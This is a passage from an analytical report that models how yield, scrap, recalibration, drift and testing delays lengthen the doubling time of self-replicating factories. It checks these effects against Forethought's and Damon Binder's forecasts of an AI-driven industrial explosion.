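Together, the first three losses lengthen any doubling time by 21 per cent. Factories that would double every 12 months on output alone take 14.5 months, and those that would double every 24 months take 29. Extra retirement adds a larger percentage when growth is slow. A rate of 5 per cent a year would lengthen the 14.5 months to 15.8 and the 29 months to 35. Faults would stop growth in the 12-month example only if they put machines out of use after an average of 21 months.

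More checking does not always shorten the doubling time. Factories that use 5 per cent of their equipment for checking and have a 90 per cent yield grow as fast as those that use 10 per cent and have a 95 per cent yield. The extra checks are worthwhile only if they raise the yield further or keep faulty machines out of the stock. A similar trade-off applies to cells, which grow fastest at an intermediate error rate.

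The model underestimates how much low yields slow growth, because it ignores the materials that go into scrap. Suppose half of all output replaces the materials and parts that production uses up. Only the other half can enlarge the stock, so scrapping 5 per cent of output reduces growth by 10 per cent. The doubling time in the example is then 15.3 months. A yield of 79 per cent raises it to 24 months, and growth stops at a yield of 50 per cent. Melting down the scrap would recover some of the metal, but the work of machining it would be lost.

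### When to recalibrate

Frequent recalibration takes up time, while infrequent recalibration lets drift reduce output. Suppose each recalibration costs a share c of one generation's output, and drift reduces output by a further b in every generation until the next recalibration. With n generations between recalibrations, the average loss is

c/n + bn/2

This is smallest when

n = √(2c/b)

The formula is the same as the one for checking a machine after collisions, with generations in place of hours. The formula and the figures that follow were derived for this report. If c is 5 per cent and b is 0.4 per cent, the best interval between checks is five generations.

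| Generations between recalibrations | Lost to recalibration | Lost to drift | Total loss | Doubling time, starting from 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.7 months |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 12.4 months |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 12.2 months |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 12.3 months |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 12.5 months |
| 50 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 13.3 months |

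At the best interval, drift and recalibration together add about a week to the doubling time. The exact interval matters little, since anything from three to eight generations keeps the loss of output below 2.3 per cent. Misjudging the drift rate also does limited harm. If drift were actually four times as fast as estimated, recalibrating every five generations would lose 5 per cent of output, compared with 4 per cent on the best schedule.

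Recalibration could make even the 5 per cent loss per generation in Kowald's model of decaying space probes manageable. If it restored a probe completely and used up 5 per cent of a generation's output, recalibrating every generation or every second generation would hold the average loss to 7.5 per cent, and the line would never die out.

The formula fails when drift causes a sudden breakdown instead of a gradual loss. For example, a machine might have 100 critical dimensions, each with a tolerance of 10 micrometres. If each round of copying adds a bias of 1 micrometre and a random error with a standard deviation of 1 micrometre to each dimension, about 0.3 per cent of third-generation machines have at least one dimension out of tolerance. The share rises to 13 per cent in the fourth generation and 72 per cent in the fifth.

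An owner who watched only output would see almost no loss for three generations, conclude that b was tiny, and choose a very long interval between recalibrations. It is safer to measure the drift directly and recalibrate well before it reaches the limit, because recalibrating slightly too early does little harm.

The formula also assumes that recalibration removes all the drift, which requires a reference that has not drifted too.

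In practice, wear may determine how often a machine needs recalibrating. If a generation takes 12 months and a machine wears out of tolerance in a year of continuous work, it needs recalibrating about once per generation. Recalibrating it against a good reference also removes inherited drift. Losing 5 per cent of a year's output is equivalent to stopping the machine for 18 days. If recalibration took a week, the loss would be about 2 per cent.

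### Two forecasts of about a year

Two recent forecasts estimate that industry could have a doubling time of about a year if AI and robots did all the work using today's production methods.

The first estimate comes from Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They start by comparing factories' output with their value. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake). If all that value went into more factories, the capital would double in about two years. They then allow for construction time and labour costs, which this comparison leaves out, but expect running factories day and night to outweigh the labour costs. They also think AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and settle on about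 a year or less.

Their other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and did twice as much per hour would be worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Building factories quickly would raise the cost and lengthen the estimate to one to two years. Replacing engineers and managers with cheap AI labour would then bring it back to about a year or less. Forethought gives this method less weight, and elsewhere in the same appendix suggests a doubling time of a few years.

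The second forecast comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He combines them with data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out to calculate the fastest the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying automaton.

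Binder calculates the growth rate for four levels of use of existing plants, and the next table converts these rates into doubling times. The last column includes the cost of robots and computing, more expensive mining and energy, and delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

| How intensively plants run | Doubling time with free labour | Doubling time with costs and delays |
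|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 13.6 months | 18.5 months |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 10.8 months | 15.1 months |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 9.8 months | 14.1 months |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 6.0 months | 8.8 months |

Binder expects an economy run by robots to fall between the last two rows. Consumption would slow its growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), which restates the results, he estimates a doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half of its output.

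Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that industry could not reach these rates at once because the US economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. According to Binder's article, electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again.

### What the accounts already include

Neither forecast has a separate term for inspection or scrap, but both rely on records of real factories, which already inspect their products, scrap some of them and stop for repairs. Multiplying the forecasts by the losses in the model would therefore count some losses twice.

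A version of Binder's calculation with only one product, simplified for this report, shows where these costs appear. Each unit of output either replaces inputs that production used up, replaces worn-out equipment, or adds to the stock. The growth rate is therefore

g = (1 − a)/k − δ

where a is the share of output that production uses up as inputs, k is the equipment needed per unit of yearly output, and δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year. A factory that scraps parts buys more steel for each machine it sells, which raises a. Its measuring machines are part of its equipment, and they raise k. So does downtime, because a factory that stops for recalibration needs more equipment for the same output. When a factory discards a faulty machine early, the retirement records that determine δ should reflect it.

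Subtracting typical quality-control losses from Binder's results would therefore count them twice. Applying the losses in the first example to his growth rate for round-the-clock work would lengthen the doubling time from 14.1 months to 17, and nearly all of that increase would come from double counting. The full deduction is appropriate for an estimate based on how fast machines can cut and assemble parts under ideal conditions.

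The same is true of Forethought's comparison of value and capital. Value added is what a factory earns from its products minus what it pays for inputs, so scrap already lowers it. The payback calculation is less complete because, although the robot's price includes its maker's inspection and scrap costs, the calculation assumes that the robot works three times as many hours as a person. If that person works eight hours a day, the robot has no time left for maintenance.

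Binder's fastest case allows for no downtime, so its working time has to be reduced to include recalibration. A 3 per cent reduction would lengthen its doubling time from 8.8 months to 9.0. His round-the-clock case already allows for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. With free labour, it grows 38 per cent more slowly than the case without downtime, which leaves ample time for recalibration.

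Running machines for longer also wears them out sooner. In his main results, Binder assumes that equipment lasts the same number of years however hard it works. He estimates that if wear instead rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points in the round-the-clock case and 9 points in the fastest one. With free labour, the doubling time would rise from 9.8 to 10.1 months in the first case and from 6.0 to 6.4 months in the second.

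A potentially larger omission is the poor yield of new factories. Suppose a new plant starts with output 20 per cent below normal and improves steadily until it catches up after a year. If industry adds or replaces a tenth of its plants each year, it loses about 1 per cent of total output, which the accounts already include. But when industry doubles every year, half of its plants are less than a year old. The loss rises to a little over 5 per cent, which lengthens a 12-month doubling time to about 12.7 months (this report's calculation). Part 3 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for part of this by adding a delay for starting up chip factories and similar plants.

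The forecasts also assume that robots can do the work of human inspectors. Binder replaces all labour with robots and computing, so his estimate includes the cost of inspection. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the doubling time under round-the-clock operation rises from about 11 months to 18, excluding mining costs and delays. But if robots cannot do some of the checking at any price, human inspectors might limit how fast the whole system grows.

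The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that such weak links make growth accelerate remarkably slowly, because the tasks still done by people limit total output even after machines have taken over most others. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If inspection were that task, production could double just over four times, less than a third of the doublings needed to go from a million machines to 10 billion. The freed workers would also have to learn the job, and scraping a machine tool by hand takes a great deal of skill.

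Quality control could also improve. If existing factories scrap 5 per cent of their output and half of all output goes to replace inputs, eliminating scrap would increase the output available for growth by more than a tenth. However, a forecast that already includes gains from better management by AI should not add this gain separately. Forethought's factor of two to four presumably includes some reduction in waste.

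### Doubling in months or weeks

Part 3 of the series drops the assumption that production methods stay the same and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder removes offices and other things that only human workers need, brings average factories closer to the best ones, and brings back older methods that use more labour and less machinery. He also proposes cheaper equipment with a shorter life, because a machine that lasts 30 years would be a negligible part of a rapidly growing stock for most of that time.

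Binder weighs the lower price of cheaper equipment against its faster wear, but such equipment may also be less accurate if it is lighter, because lighter machines bend and vibrate more. Older methods may also lower quality. A ton of steel from 1947 is easy to compare with a ton from 2017, but an older machine may not hold the same tolerance as a newer one of the same price. Binder is less confident in comparisons based on price than in those based on physical units.

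Fast growth also makes waiting more expensive. Binder gives a simple model in which new equipment starts work only after a fixed delay. If stock would grow at a rate r without the delay, it grows at the rate g that satisfies

g = r × e^(−gτ)

where τ is the delay. When the delay is much shorter than the doubling time, it makes little difference. When it is longer, it largely determines the growth rate, and more productive equipment helps much less.

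Binder applies the model to construction, but it works equally well for measuring and testing. The next table, calculated for this report, assumes that every new machine has to wait before it can start work.

| Doubling time with no wait | With a 1-day wait | With a 7-day wait | With a 28-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 366 days | 370 days | 384 days |
| 182 days | 183 days | 187 days | 200 days |
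| 35 days | 36 days | 40 days | 51 days |
| 7 days | 7.7 days | 10.9 days | 19.2 days |

A wait of a day or more is plausible for precision equipment. A cast-iron machine bed 10 centimetres thick that starts 20°C warmer than the room would take about 19 hours in still air to cool to within 0.4°C of room temperature. We calculated this by assuming that both faces lose 10 watts per square metre for each degree of difference. A fan would speed up the cooling. Scraping a machine by hand can take a week, and Binder lists other steps that AI cannot eliminate, including hardening concrete, curing furnace linings and gradually improving yields in chip factories.

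These waits hardly affect a doubling time of a year, and they lengthen one of four to eight months only modestly. They matter much more for proposals to double in weeks. In a comment on Part 3, a reader who had made his own estimate for a self-copying machine shop suggests making everything five times smaller. Most industrial processes would then run about five times as fast, and he calculates a doubling time of about five weeks.

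Smaller machines would cool faster, but they would also need tighter tolerances. A 10-micrometre tolerance becomes 2 micrometres on a machine one fifth the size. If copying still added a bias of 1 micrometre and a random error of the same size, the first copy could be out by 4 micrometres. Correcting every part to within 1.5 micrometres would be just enough, but the factory would have to repeat the correction in every generation. The proposal would avoid this repeated correction only if copying errors shrank along with the machines.

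Forethought uses animals to estimate how fast self-copying machines could eventually multiply. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks in good conditions, so quality control does not rule out fast doubling in general. But cells proofread molecules in a fraction of a second and have no metal parts to cut or cool, so the comparison is weak evidence about machine tools.

Some faults appear only after long use, so more testing at the start will not find them. Suppose a new bearing design fails after six months of work. When the first failures occur, 29 per cent of the machines will be less than six months old if the stock doubles every year, and 97 per cent if it doubles every five weeks. Scrapping every machine with the new bearing would set either stock back by six months, which is half a doubling for the slower stock but more than five doublings for the faster one. The owners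 could avoid this loss by testing each design change on a few machines for six months before using it in the rest, though the faster stock would double five times with the old design in the meantime.
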